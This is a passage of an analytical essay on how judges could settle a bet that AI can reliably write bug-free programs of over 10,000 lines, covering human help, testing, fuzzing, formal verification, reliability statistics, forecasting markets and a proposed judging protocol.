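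Yang and colleagues' practical solution is to ban the particular package that already does the job. Their system prevents its installation, blocks the websites where programmers publish code, and scans the finished program for any attempt to use the package. Other libraries remain available. If the judge also counts only lines the AI wrote towards the 10,000, this approach probably comes closest to what Marcus wanted.

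Such a ban cannot stop a model from reproducing a library from memory. Yang and colleagues renamed the projects in their documents, but they acknowledge a model might still recognize a project and recall its code. Epoch AI checked its target programs for signs of memorization. AI rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did, so memory is probably not the main explanation for its successes, though it may have contributed. A judge can compare the agent's files with the public versions and should treat long identical passages as existing code, even though the AI typed them.

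### Human help

People can help before the agent starts by writing the harness, which has a large effect on the results. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 Zero2Repo tasks in the Codex harness but only 12 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode and 11 in Claude Code. Yang and colleagues used one run per task, so some of these differences may be chance, but Peng and colleagues also found that all six of the models they tested did worse in one harness than in another. These are general-purpose harnesses, which the 2027 bet seems to permit.

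Choosing the subtasks is a more serious form of help. If a person divides a 10,000-line program into 200 functions and describes each one, the person has done the design and the agent only has to write 200 short pieces of code. Models could already do some of that in 2021. A harness that prompts the agent to make a plan and work through it is different, because the AI still chooses the parts.

Help with failures varies in the same way. Any user might report "It crashes when I open an empty file", but "You are reading the first record before checking that there is one" is a programmer's diagnosis, and someone who corrects the line has written part of the program. The coding item does not prevent the agent from finding and fixing its own mistakes, so bugs in a first draft do not matter. Running the agent ten times and submitting the only good result involves no programming either, but it hides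 nine failures that matter when judging whether the agent can write such programs "reliably".

A strict rule on human help would not be expensive to meet. Epoch AI reports that in one of the largest MirrorCode tasks, the AI worked for 19 days without human intervention for $2,600, far below the $1 million that Marcus and Brundage suggest. A reasonable rule is therefore to let people prepare the harness and the specification, and afterwards do only what a non-expert user could.

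To apply any such rule, a judge needs a record from the time of the work, because it is very hard to reconstruct later who fixed what. It should contain:

- the exact version of the model, the harness and its standing instructions, with the date of the last change to each;
- the specification as the agent first received it, and every later message from a person, word for word;
- the full history of the code, with each change marked as the agent's or a person's;
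- the hours that each person worked, and on what;
- every run, including those that people abandoned, with its cost;
- the libraries the program uses, and what the agent could reach on the internet.

Software can save most of this automatically. Yang and colleagues keep the logs of the agent and of the final tests, along with the model and harness version, and record whether an unsuccessful run failed its tests or ran out of time. The code's history is the most valuable record because it lets a judge go back to the last version before any person edited the code. If that version already meets the specification, the later edits do not matter.

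Marcus and Brundage gave the judges broad discretion, so the judges can be strict on one of the points below and lenient on another, as long as they decide before they see the program.

| Clause | Point to settle | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Code of more than 10,000 lines" | What counts as a line | Physical lines after automatic formatting, without blank lines, comments, tests, generated or unused code | Every physical line in the files |
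| | Padding | The task must need the length | Any program that is long enough |
| | A compact solution to a large task | Fails if it has 10,000 lines or fewer | Passes if it does everything that a longer human program does |
| | Type of program | Any type, including highly specialized ones | Typical software, such as a website |
| "Natural language specification" | Form | A document in ordinary language that describes only behaviour | Also an existing program or an expert's test suite |
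| | Questions from the agent | None | Allowed, and the answers join the specification |
| "Non-expert user" | Who qualifies | Someone who cannot program and gives no technical advice | Anyone who does not edit the code |
| "Gluing together code from existing libraries" | Permitted libraries | The standard library only | As many as ordinary programmers use |
| | Code recalled from memory | Long passages identical to public code do not count | Everything the AI typed counts |
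| Human help (not mentioned) | Before the run | A general-purpose harness | A harness adapted to the task within ten person-weeks |
| | During the run | None, or only what a non-expert user could say | Choosing subtasks and making small repairs within the same ten weeks |

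## Deciding whether a program is free of bugs

Once a program qualifies, a judge needs to know what it is supposed to do before looking for bugs. A calculator that gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 has a bug if its specification requires the usual order of operations. The same code gives the right answer if the calculator is meant to work strictly from left to right, as some simple ones do. A program is therefore bug-free only with respect to a specification, meaning that no input makes it do something the specification rules out.

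### Why ordinary language leaves cases open

Suppose a library's specification contains this sentence: "Charge 20 cents for each day that a book is late, up to a maximum of $5." A borrower returns two books, each 20 days late, and the program charges $8. One reader calls this a bug, because the maximum is $5. Another thinks the program is right, because the maximum applies to each book separately and the charge for each is only $4. Both readings are reasonable, and testing the program can't show which one the library meant. But a charge of $10 would be a bug on either reading.

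The sentence also leaves some matters open, such as whether to charge for days when the library is closed. A longer specification leaves fewer gaps, but even careful ones have some. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the 1999 standard for the programming language C has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which deprive a program of any meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. The C standard at least identifies these gaps, so a judge knows not to blame the compiler for what happens there, whereas the library's sentence doesn't identify its own.

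Experts disagree about real programs too. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post from the curl file-transfer project, describes an AI-written report with five "confirmed" findings, of which only one held up.

A fair rule for the coding item is to count a behaviour as a bug only if it is wrong on every reasonable reading of the specification. This resolves ambiguities in the AI's favour, but its program must still be consistent. If the library program applies the $5 maximum to each book on one screen and to the whole visit on another, at least one screen is wrong on either reading.

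### Tests

The simplest check is an example test. Somebody chooses an input, works out the right answer and compares it with the program's output. A pass shows that the program is right for that input, and perhaps for similar ones. Trying every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers, a common size, has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

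Example tests are weakest when the AI can see them, because it can then write code that handles those examples and little else. A hidden test suite prevents this. If the hidden tests are a random sample of what users will do, they also estimate how often the program fails. A program that fails on a fraction f of inputs passes n such tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f = 0.1% and n = 3,000. Passing all 3,000 tests is good evidence that the program fails less than once in a thousand uses, but the program could still have dozens of bugs that each affect one user in a million.

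Running tests costs almost nothing. The expense is in writing them, since an expert has to work out thousands of right answers.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing avoids that work by generating inputs automatically, often millions of them. But since nobody has worked out the right answers, a fuzzer can only detect behaviour that would be wrong for any input, such as a crash, a freeze or an attempt to use memory the program isn't allowed to use. It would miss a bug that made a library program double everyone's fines. Programmers can add general rules for it to check, such as that a fine is never negative, but a doubled fine would satisfy that rule too.

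Fuzzing is cheap and finds many bugs. OSS-Fuzz, a free service for open-source software, tests over 1,300 projects and has helped to find thousands of bugs, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. GitHub also found that even after years of fuzzing, projects can contain serious vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit. One in FFmpeg, a program that processes video, remained for 16 years. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the bug. Running a line is not enough to show that it is correct, because it can work for almost all data and fail for one rare combination.

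The AI company Anthropic found the FFmpeg bug with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the model also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, many of them ten or twenty years old. Judges can also use such models, so the coding item is harder to satisfy than it was in 2022, because a bug that would once have stayed hidden for decades may now be found during judging.

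### Comparison with another program

If several programs follow the same specification, a judge can give them all the same input and compare the outputs. This exposes wrong answers even when nothing crashes, and the judge doesn't need to know the right answer in advance.

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers in this way. They wrote Csmith, a 40,000-line program that generates random C programs. Each program prints a number that summarizes the final values of its variables. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the numbers. If one compiler's number differs from the rest, that compiler is probably at fault. The method requires each program to have exactly one correct result, so Csmith has to avoid generating code whose result the C standard leaves open. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from this requirement.

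Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They found 202 of the bugs in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two leading open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. These compilers already had large test suites, but the researchers say that fixed suites contain too few unusual combinations of language features.

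The method fails if all the programs make the same mistake. Yang, Chen and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result, but they cite an earlier experiment in which separately written programs shared a substantial number of errors. The method also tests only what the generator produces. Csmith's programs had no text strings or decimal fractions, so the results don't show how compilers handle those.

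A judge of the coding item will usually have at most one reference program. If the two programs give different results, one of them is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. The judge can avoid having to decide by treating the reference program as correct, including its mistakes, as Epoch AI's MirrorCode does. The comparison takes little work if a reference program exists, but otherwise somebody has to write the program a second time.

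### Formal verification

All of these methods cover only the inputs tried, whereas a proof can cover every input. Formal verification means writing the specification in mathematical notation and proving that the code meets it. A proof assistant checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C follow a specification of everything the kernel should do. They first proved that a detailed design meets the specification, then that the C code meets the design. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

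The proof and its supporting libraries came to 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into proving seL4 itself and most of the rest into reusable tools. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Marcus and Brundage suggest ten person-weeks for each task, roughly a fiftieth of the time spent proving seL4, so a proof on this scale fits their terms only if AI writes most of it.

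Before verification began in earnest, student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. Verification uncovered another 144, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the design. This led Klein and colleagues to suggest that normal testing misses simple faults as well as subtle ones.

Even so, a proved program can still have bugs, for two reasons. One is that the proof's assumptions may be wrong. In a talk about the project, Klein and colleagues showed a slide with the words "0 bugs" and an asterisk that led to "conditions apply". They had assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct, along with about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines. The team later removed the need to trust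 the compiler by proving that its output matches the C code. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel has since grown to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines, and its proofs to well over a million.

Bugs can also come from the specification. Klein and colleagues conceded that a verified program has precisely the bugs its specification contains, but replied that the specification is a third as long as the code and easier to reason about. That helps, but people still get specifications wrong. NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked, counted about 150 bugs in the specification of seL4. Nor can anyone prove that a specification is what its users want, because, as Heiser explains, their expectations are informal. One can only prove that it has particular properties, for example that it keeps confidential data confidential.

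Later searches for bugs in verified software found them in just these places. Csmith found errors in CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages have been proved correct. Six were in an early stage that the proof did not cover. Others occurred because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number. Yang, Chen and colleagues found errors in the optimizing stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and its latest version was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no mistranslation.

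Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers. They read the code, wrote tests and disrupted the network and file system to see what would happen. In over eight months they found 16 bugs:

- 11 were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server assumed that a message always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it did not.
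- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs.
- Two were in specifications, one of which did not rule out carrying out the same request twice.

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers keep their copies consistent. They found none, although such bugs are common in unverified systems. They caution that three research prototypes are a small sample. Still, their results and those for CompCert suggest that a judge with a verified program should spend most of the time on the specification and the unverified code around the proof.

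### How many bugs people leave in

Researchers usually measure the quality of code by its fault density, the number of known bugs per thousand lines. In *An Overview of Software Defect Density*, Shah and Morisio collected published figures for 109 projects and found a median of 4.3 bugs per thousand lines after release and a mean of 7.47. Large projects had lower densities than small ones. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of 1 to 3. The book chapter *Introduction and Overview* gives an average of 1.05 for engineers in organizations with the top rating for managing software development. At that rate, a flight management system of a million lines would go into service with more than a thousand bugs.

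A few teams have done far better. Praxis High Integrity Systems, a British company that specializes in critical software, wrote formal specifications and used a restricted programming language that rules out many common mistakes. Its *Recent Results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (2005) gives defect densities from 0.04 to 0.75 for four projects and zero for a fifth.

If each line contains a bug with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that 10,000 lines contain none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. At one bug per thousand lines, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. For a 90% chance of no bugs, p can be at most 1 − 0.9^(1/10000), or about one bug per 95,000 lines.

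| Software | Reported by | Bugs per 1,000 lines | Chance of no bugs in 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 109 projects | Shah and Morisio | 4.3 | Practically zero |
| Top level of process maturity | *Introduction and Overview* | 1.05 | 0.003% |
| CDIS (1992) | Praxis High Integrity Systems | 0.75 | 0.06% |
| SHOLIS (1997) | Praxis High Integrity Systems | 0.22 | 11% |
| SAWCS (2001) | Praxis High Integrity Systems | 0.05 | 61% |
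| MULTOS CA (1999) | Praxis High Integrity Systems | 0.04 | 67% |
| Needed for a 90% chance | Calculation above | 0.0105 | 90% |

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats bugs as independent, but some programs have many more than others. An average of one bug per thousand lines could mean that half of all programs have two per thousand and the other half have none.

The densities are probably too low, since they include only the bugs that people have found. Before verification, seL4 had 16 known defects, or about 1.8 per 1,000 lines, well within the rule of thumb. Verification found another 144, which raised the density to about 18. The kernel was still in development, so released software may have fewer undiscovered bugs, but the vulnerabilities that Anthropic found show that it has some.

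Praxis's fifth project, Tokeneer, is the closest human equivalent to the coding item. The software controls the door to a secure room by checking a visitor's smartcard and fingerprint, and the US National Security Agency commissioned it as an experiment. Its core has 9,939 lines, just short of the 10,000 that Marcus chose. Three people working part-time spent 260 person-days on the project and wrote a formal specification of about 100 pages. Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006) reported in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* that independent testing and later use had revealed no defects. The testers had logged two failures, but both concerned things missing from the user manual, and Barnes and colleagues did not count them as errors in the core.

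*Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) reports that researchers found five defects in Tokeneer's core after the company released the whole project to them in 2008. Two were harmless and three were potential security holes. *Bursting the formal methods bubble* (Jones, 2017), a message to a mailing list on system safety, suggests that people had found few bugs because hardly anyone had seriously used the program. It also cites an analysis that found 20 new problems, half of which could make the system fail. Barnes's count covers only the core, which may explain some of the difference. Even by her count, a judge who called Tokeneer bug-free in 2006 would have been wrong.

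### Whether the standard is too high

One objection to the coding item is that people cannot meet it either, and the figures support this. Ordinary professional teams have practically no chance of writing 10,000 lines without a bug, and even the best Praxis projects fell short of what a 90% success rate would require. If a human expert would fail the test, an AI's failure does not show that it is less capable than the expert.

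The reply is that a forecaster can choose any standard, and the forecast can be right or wrong whether or not people can meet it. Machines already outperform people at many tasks, such as arithmetic. Marcus wrote "bug-free", and a judge cannot ignore the word because it is hard to satisfy.

The reply defends the wording as a prediction, but it does not make the coding item a good measure of general intelligence. Marcus's definition of AGI in the letter required roughly human reliability, and the coding item requires much more. In the 2027 bet, he and Brundage also classed the task as work for human experts, which is hard to reconcile with literally requiring zero bugs in every program. Their judges would have good reason to adopt a standard that an excellent human team could meet at least sometimes. The 2022 offer does not classify the task this way, so its literal wording carries more weight.

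### What a judge can decide

Some readings of "bug-free" allow a judge to reject a program but never to accept one.

| Reading of "bug-free" | Can a judge show that a program fails? | Can a judge show that it passes? |
|---|---|---|
| It always does what the user wanted | Only where the user's wishes are clear | No |
| It never departs from a specification in ordinary language | Yes, with one behaviour that is wrong on every reasonable reading | No |
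| It never departs from a formal specification | Yes, with one counterexample | Yes, with a machine-checked proof, if the assumptions hold |
| A fixed search finds no bugs | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed search finds no serious bugs | Yes, if the judge has defined "serious" | Yes, on the same condition |
| The same search finds no more bugs than in a comparable human program | Yes | Yes |

The formal reading gives the strongest result, but the coding item calls for instructions in ordinary language. Someone, possibly the AI, has to translate them into formal notation, and the judge has to read the translation to check it. The item also doesn't require a proof, so a judge who insisted on one would be adding a condition.

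Comparing the program with a human's would directly address the objection that people make mistakes too. However, it would change the standard from "bug-free" to "as good as a person's", so a program with 40 known bugs could pass. Allowing minor bugs would stay closer to the original wording. The prediction market on the coding item uses a similar standard, "reasonably" bug-free code.

For most programs, the best option is probably to count the program as bug-free if a fixed search finds no bugs, or no serious ones if the judge wants to allow for human standards. Before seeing the program, the judge would settle on the hidden tests, the hours of fuzzing, a comparison with a reference program if there is one, and a review of the code by experts and AI models. The search also needs a closing date, or the verdict could change years later, as it would have for Tokeneer. To decide whether the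 AI works "reliably", the judge would have to repeat the search on several programs.

A judge can measure how thorough the search is by planting bugs. Suppose an assistant puts 100 different bugs into copies of the program, and the search finds 95 of them. If the program's own bugs are about as hard to find, the search has a 5% chance of missing any one of them. If there are three, the chance of missing them all is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. Real bugs may be harder to find than planted ones, especially if the AI has already tested its code and removed the easy ones. The assistant should model the planted bugs on ones that survived testing in real software, like the one in FFmpeg.

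## Turning the sentence into a test that can be run

"Reliably" describes the AI and not one program, so a judge has to test a sample of its work. An AI that writes a bug-free program one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one in 20 attempts, so someone who publishes only the best of 20 will usually publish a bug-free program.

### How many successes it takes

Suppose an AI succeeds on a proportion p of tasks, and a judge gives it n tasks drawn at random. It succeeds on all of them with probability pⁿ. If p is 80% and n is 20, this is about 1%, so 20 successes in a row practically rule out an AI that is right only 80% of the time. At p = 90% the chance is 12%, which is too high to rule out. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would give such a good result less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that survives is the solution of pⁿ = 0.05:

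p = 0.05^(1/n)

If an AI succeeds on all 20 of 20 tasks, that supports a success rate of at least about 86% at 95% confidence. The true rate may be much higher, since an AI that never fails would also get 20 out of 20. At the same confidence level, the AI needs 59 straight successes to show a rate of at least 95%, and 299 to show at least 99%. If one failure is allowed, showing 95% takes 93 tasks instead of 59.

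The ordinary meaning of "reliable" does not settle which of these rates is high enough. Nobody would call a car reliable if it started on 86% of mornings, but a builder who finished 86% of jobs without a serious mistake might have a good reputation.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are chosen at random. If Brundage picked them, 20 successes would show only that he knows what the AI is good at. The result also applies only to the kind of task in the pool, so a judge can learn little from 20 command-line tools about how well the AI writes accounting software.

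### Usually right and always right

An AI that gets almost every question right on a single try can do noticeably worse when it has to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four equally difficult versions, which may differ in names, clause order or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in all.

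The measure behind the lower figure is the counterpart of pass@k, the score that Chen and colleagues used for Codex. If a model is right on c of n tries, the chance that k tries picked at random are all right is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and set k to 4. If a model is right on five of the six tries, its pass@4 is 100%, because any four tries include a success. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries are all successes. The researchers scored each family by multiplying the pass^4 values of its four questions. This scoring makes small differences between models large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on families.

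The drop would have been larger if failures were random. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets 16 out of 16 only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because their failures cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. If coding agents behave similarly, repeating a task will show whether an agent is inconsistent on it, but finding other tasks that the agent always fails requires testing new ones. A judge who can pay for 50 runs should therefore use 50 different tasks.

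The 86% is not a forecast for programming. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong, and they attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual errors, which matter little for most code. The models also had no tools, whereas a coding agent can run its program and correct it. People are not perfectly consistent either. Volunteers working with pen and paper got 91% of the basic versions of the questions right, below the best models' score on a single try.

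### Other people's versions of the test

People can disagree about whether the same AI satisfies the coding item. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts on the website LessWrong, said that AI could perhaps do only one task on a list of Marcus's, a reading task. A commenter replied that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the coding item too, since 10,000 lines is not a lot in some languages.

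Forecasting websites have to settle such disagreements before they can declare a question true or false, and they sometimes fail. LordNPython (2023), in *When will a free and public AI be able to write working*, asked Metaculus users when a free and public AI would be able to write working programs of 50,000 lines or more. The median answer of 38 forecasters was July 2026, but Metaculus annulled the question in June 2024. The 2027 bet has no similar provision for annulment. Brundage pays if the panel finds that AI can do fewer than eight tasks, so a task that the judges cannot settle presumably counts against him.

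Metaculus also has a question on the coding item itself, which keeps the words "reliably" and "bug-free" and has a deadline of the end of 2029. The forecast rose from 88% to 90% in October 2024 and was 95% by November 2025. An older question by Anthony, *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, had a forecast of 63%.

On Manifold, where people bet play money, the user Vluzko posted the question *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*. Vluzko dropped the "bug-free" requirement as "silly" and "untestable", and will accept a program of at least 10,000 lines that has no more bugs than a human's version. Traders gave this an 80% chance in July 2025. The comparison requires a human version, which would be expensive to commission. If the task is to rebuild an existing program, the judge already has one, but years of use may have removed most of its bugs,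 so the fair comparison is with its first release. Vluzko also admits that weighing many small bugs against a few significant ones will be a matter of subjective impression, and does not say how often the AI must succeed.

Logan Zoellner set a shorter but more detailed task in Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able* (2024). The AI gets a design document of up to 3,000 words in plain English and must write a program of at least 2,000 lines that runs correctly and meets every requirement. Access to the AI must cost less than $50. The program needs several user interfaces, a database and parts that run at the same time. It also has to combine the output of several AI models, at least one of them less than 30 days old, which makes the task a poor measure of programming ability alone. In 2025, Zoellner reported that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could consistently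 write about 250 lines before it began to make basic errors and ignore instructions. Traders put the chance of success at 12% in early December 2025.

Two of Zoellner's rules would also help a judge of the coding item. The first allows the AI any number of attempts, but the AI itself must pick out the successful program. This lets an agent test and discard its own drafts, and prevents a person from hiding its failures. The second excludes prompts that someone has improved through repeated exchanges with the model. A trader objected that people could do this in private and submit only the final prompt. A judge can prevent that by having someone else write the specification.

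Zoellner's question also shows why the rules should be final before anyone starts. It originally limited prompts to 500 words. When Zoellner raised that limit, he added a note that gives the program's minimum length as 500 lines, although the main criteria still require 2,000. In Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line*, which is about reorganizing existing code, one trader thought AI might already be able to do the task but found the criteria too loose to invest much.

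| Version | How often the AI must succeed | How good the program must be | Length in lines | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, coding item | "Reliably" | "Bug-free" | More than 10,000 | End of 2029 | 95% (November 2025) |
| Manifold, Vluzko | Not stated | No more bugs than a human's version | At least 10,000 | End of 2029 | 80% (July 2025) |
| Manifold, Zoellner | Once, if the AI picks the program | Runs correctly and meets every requirement | At least 2,000 | End of 2025 | 12% (December 2025) |
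| Metaculus, LordNPython | Not stated | "Working" | At least 50,000 | None | July 2026 (annulled) |

The Metaculus question on coding has a higher probability than Vluzko's question. It should have a lower one, because any AI that reliably writes bug-free programs should also meet Vluzko's criteria. Even the October 2024 forecast on Metaculus is above the July 2025 forecast for Vluzko's question. The two websites have different users, which may explain part of the gap. But Metaculus forecasters probably also expect whoever settles the question to read "bug-free" generously. The 95% forecast is therefore weak evidence of how likely AI is to meet the literal wording.

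### The precedent in the mathematics task

The amended mathematics task in the 2027 bet is a better model for a test. It sets the number of papers, their variety and the pass mark, which is 20 out of 20. It also limits how much extra reading a proof may require, but Marcus and Brundage have not yet announced that limit, and they do not say who chooses the papers.

The number of proofs the AI must convert makes a great difference. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* uses the same task but accepts an AI that can convert 75% of the proofs in the new mathematics papers posted to a large public archive in a year. An AI with exactly that success rate would convert 20 out of 20 proofs only 0.3% of the time.

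There is a good case for requiring 20 out of 20 on the coding task as well. Both bettors accepted a perfect score as the test for the mathematics task, though its wording includes only "arbitrary", not "reliably". The coding task's wording does include "reliably", so a lower standard would be odd. However, the bettors classed the proofs as the limit of human ability and the coding task as work for experts, which might justify allowing a failure or two.

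Programs are also harder to check than formal proofs, because a search for bugs can miss some. If the search misses a proportion m of the faulty programs, an AI with a true success rate of p will appear to succeed at the rate p + (1 − p)m. A lower bound of L on the apparent rate therefore gives a lower bound of (L − m) / (1 − m) on the true rate. With L = 86% and m = 20%, the lower bound on the true rate is about 83%, so the test is still useful when the search is imperfect.

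Wrongly failing a good program does more damage than wrongly passing a bad one. If the judges wrongly fail one good program in 50, a flawless AI gets 20 out of 20 only 67% of the time. Kelly and colleagues used one model to mark the answers and another company's model to recheck those marked wrong. The second model flagged 3% of them as possibly right. A test that requires a perfect score needs a similar check and a chance to appeal.

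### What the $1 million has to cover

Marcus and Brundage allow about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks per task. Their post calls each of the ten items on the list a task, so this budget seems to cover the whole coding item. A C compiler written by coding agents cost roughly $20,000. At that price, $1 million buys 50 runs, each producing one program. If all 50 succeed, they support a success rate of at least about 94%, slightly short of 95%. Ten person-weeks of 40 hours allow eight hours per program.

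The allowance could instead apply to each program, but a test of 50 programs might then cost $50 million, which is not a modest sum. People could also spend ten weeks on each program, which is enough time to do much of the difficult work. The Tokeneer team needed about five times as long for a verified program of almost the required length.

A third possibility is that the figures apply only to what the AI needs to do the job, and not to the cost of proving that it does so reliably. This fits the purpose of the bet, which is about what is technically feasible, because an AI that can write one program for $20,000 is no less capable if the judges want to see 49 more.

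The judges can avoid choosing between these readings if the test is small enough. Twenty programs at $20,000 each cost $400,000, which is within the allowance under every reading. Cheaper programs would allow a much more demanding test. If each run cost $2,600, as one of Epoch AI's largest tasks did, $1 million would buy 384 runs, more than enough for the 299 successes needed to support a 99% success rate.

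### A protocol for the judges

The following procedure tests an AI on 20 programs. The quantities are suggestions, but the judges should fix them all before the first run.

1. **System.** Brundage names one model and one harness by 31 December 2027, and both stay unchanged during the test. He needs the developer's agreement to keep the model available, because companies replace models quickly. Before Kelly and colleagues had begun their final tests, Google had withdrawn Gemini 3.5 Flash and was passing requests for it to a newer model.

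2. **Tasks.** The judges then collect 100 existing programs, 20 from each of five ordinary kinds, such as file converters, booking systems and accounting software. Each should have taken people 15,000 to 30,000 lines, and the code should not be public. Both bettors may object to a program before the draw. A public lottery then picks four of each kind.

3. **Specifications.** An engineer who knows the program describes its behaviour in English, without describing its design. A second engineer, who has never seen the program, marks every sentence that has two reasonable meanings, and the first one rewrites it. Nobody shows a draft to the AI that is taking the test.

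4. **Runs.** The AI gets one run per program and up to $20,000 to spend on it. It can write tests and start again as often as it likes, but submits one program. It works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, without access to the internet or the original code, as in Epoch AI's tests. The judges install ordinary libraries in advance. After the start, people may only answer the AI's questions about what the program should do, and the judges add their answers to the specification. If the AI refuses the task or runs out of money, it has failed. If the judges' equipment breaks down, they repeat the run.

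5. **Hidden tests.** The judges run 3,000 tests that represent normal use and that the AI has never seen. The original program supplies the expected answers, but where it contradicts the specification, the specification decides.

6. **Fuzzing.** Each program gets 1,000 hours of processor time. Half of it goes on inputs meant to make the program crash or freeze, and half on comparing its output with the original's.

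7. **Review.** An engineer spends a week looking for bugs, with help from AI models made by two other companies. The reviewers also search copies of the program that contain 20 planted bugs. If they find fewer than 16 of these, they continue until they reach that number.

8. **Verdict.** The search closes eight weeks after the AI submits the program. A reported bug counts only if other people can reproduce it and the behaviour is wrong on every reasonable reading of the specification. It must also be serious, meaning a crash, lost data, a wrong result or a security hole. Either bettor can appeal to three engineers who took no part in the review.

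This protocol tests only the route through a written specification, which is enough. It also uses a lenient reading of "bug-free" that excludes cosmetic faults. A judge who wants the literal reading can drop "serious" from the last step.

The pass mark still has to be chosen. The table shows how often an AI with a given true success rate would pass each test, assuming the judges make no mistakes.

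| Programs | Failures allowed | Success rate that a pass supports | Passes if the true rate is 90% | Passes if it is 95% | Passes if it is 99% | Compute at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 86% | 12% | 36% | 82% | $400,000 |
| 50 | 0 | 94% | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | $1 million |
| 50 | 2 | 88% | 11% | 54% | 99% | $1 million |
| 59 | 0 | 95% | 0.2% | 5% | 55% | $1.18 million |
| 299 | 0 | 99% | Practically never | Practically never | 5% | $5.98 million |

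For the 2027 bet, 20 out of 20 is the easiest pass mark to defend, because both bettors have already accepted it for another task. But even a good AI that gets 95% of programs right would fail this test about two times in three. Fifty programs with two failures allowed would be a better test. Passing it would be evidence of a slightly higher success rate, and an AI that is right 99% of the time would almost never fail, but the test would use up the whole $1 million. The 2022 offer sets no budget and has no such precedent, so a judge could choose the larger test.

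Judging costs money too. Suppose each program takes three person-weeks, two for the specification and hidden tests and one for the review, and a person-week costs $5,000. Judging 20 programs would then cost $300,000. Using two AI models to help with the review might add $80,000, at $2,000 per model for each program. Fuzzing would add only about $1,000, if an hour on one processor core costs five cents. With the $400,000 for the AI's own runs, the total is about $780,000, or 35 times the $22,000 that the charities will receive.

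The judges can make the test much cheaper by checking one program at a time and stopping at the first failure. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time would, on average, fail for the first time on about the fifth program. The judges could also start from a published benchmark with long specifications and hidden tests, and pay only for the extra search for bugs. They would then have to use only tasks that the AI had not seen in training, and count every run, not just those its developer chose to report.

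## Large programs that coding agents have built

Coding agents have written many programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but none of the best-known ones was written under the controlled conditions that a judge would want. The engineers behind these projects have described what they gave the agents and how often they stepped in, so a judge can still assess the length of the programs, the instructions, the use of libraries and the amount of human help.

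### From small repairs to whole programs

In March 2024 Cognition introduced Devin, one of the first coding agents to attract wide attention. Cognition tested it on SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. To solve a problem, an agent has to change the project's code so that failing tests pass. Devin solved 13.86% of a sample of 570 problems, while the best earlier result was below 5%. But these were repairs to programs that people had written, and the developers' own fixes changed only about 33 lines on average.

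Microsoft reports that in ten months its engineers accepted 535 contributions from GitHub's Copilot agent to the core of .NET, a platform for running applications. Together these added over 95,000 lines, or about 180 each. However, people had already decided how the program as a whole should work, and deciding that is much of the difficulty of writing a long program.

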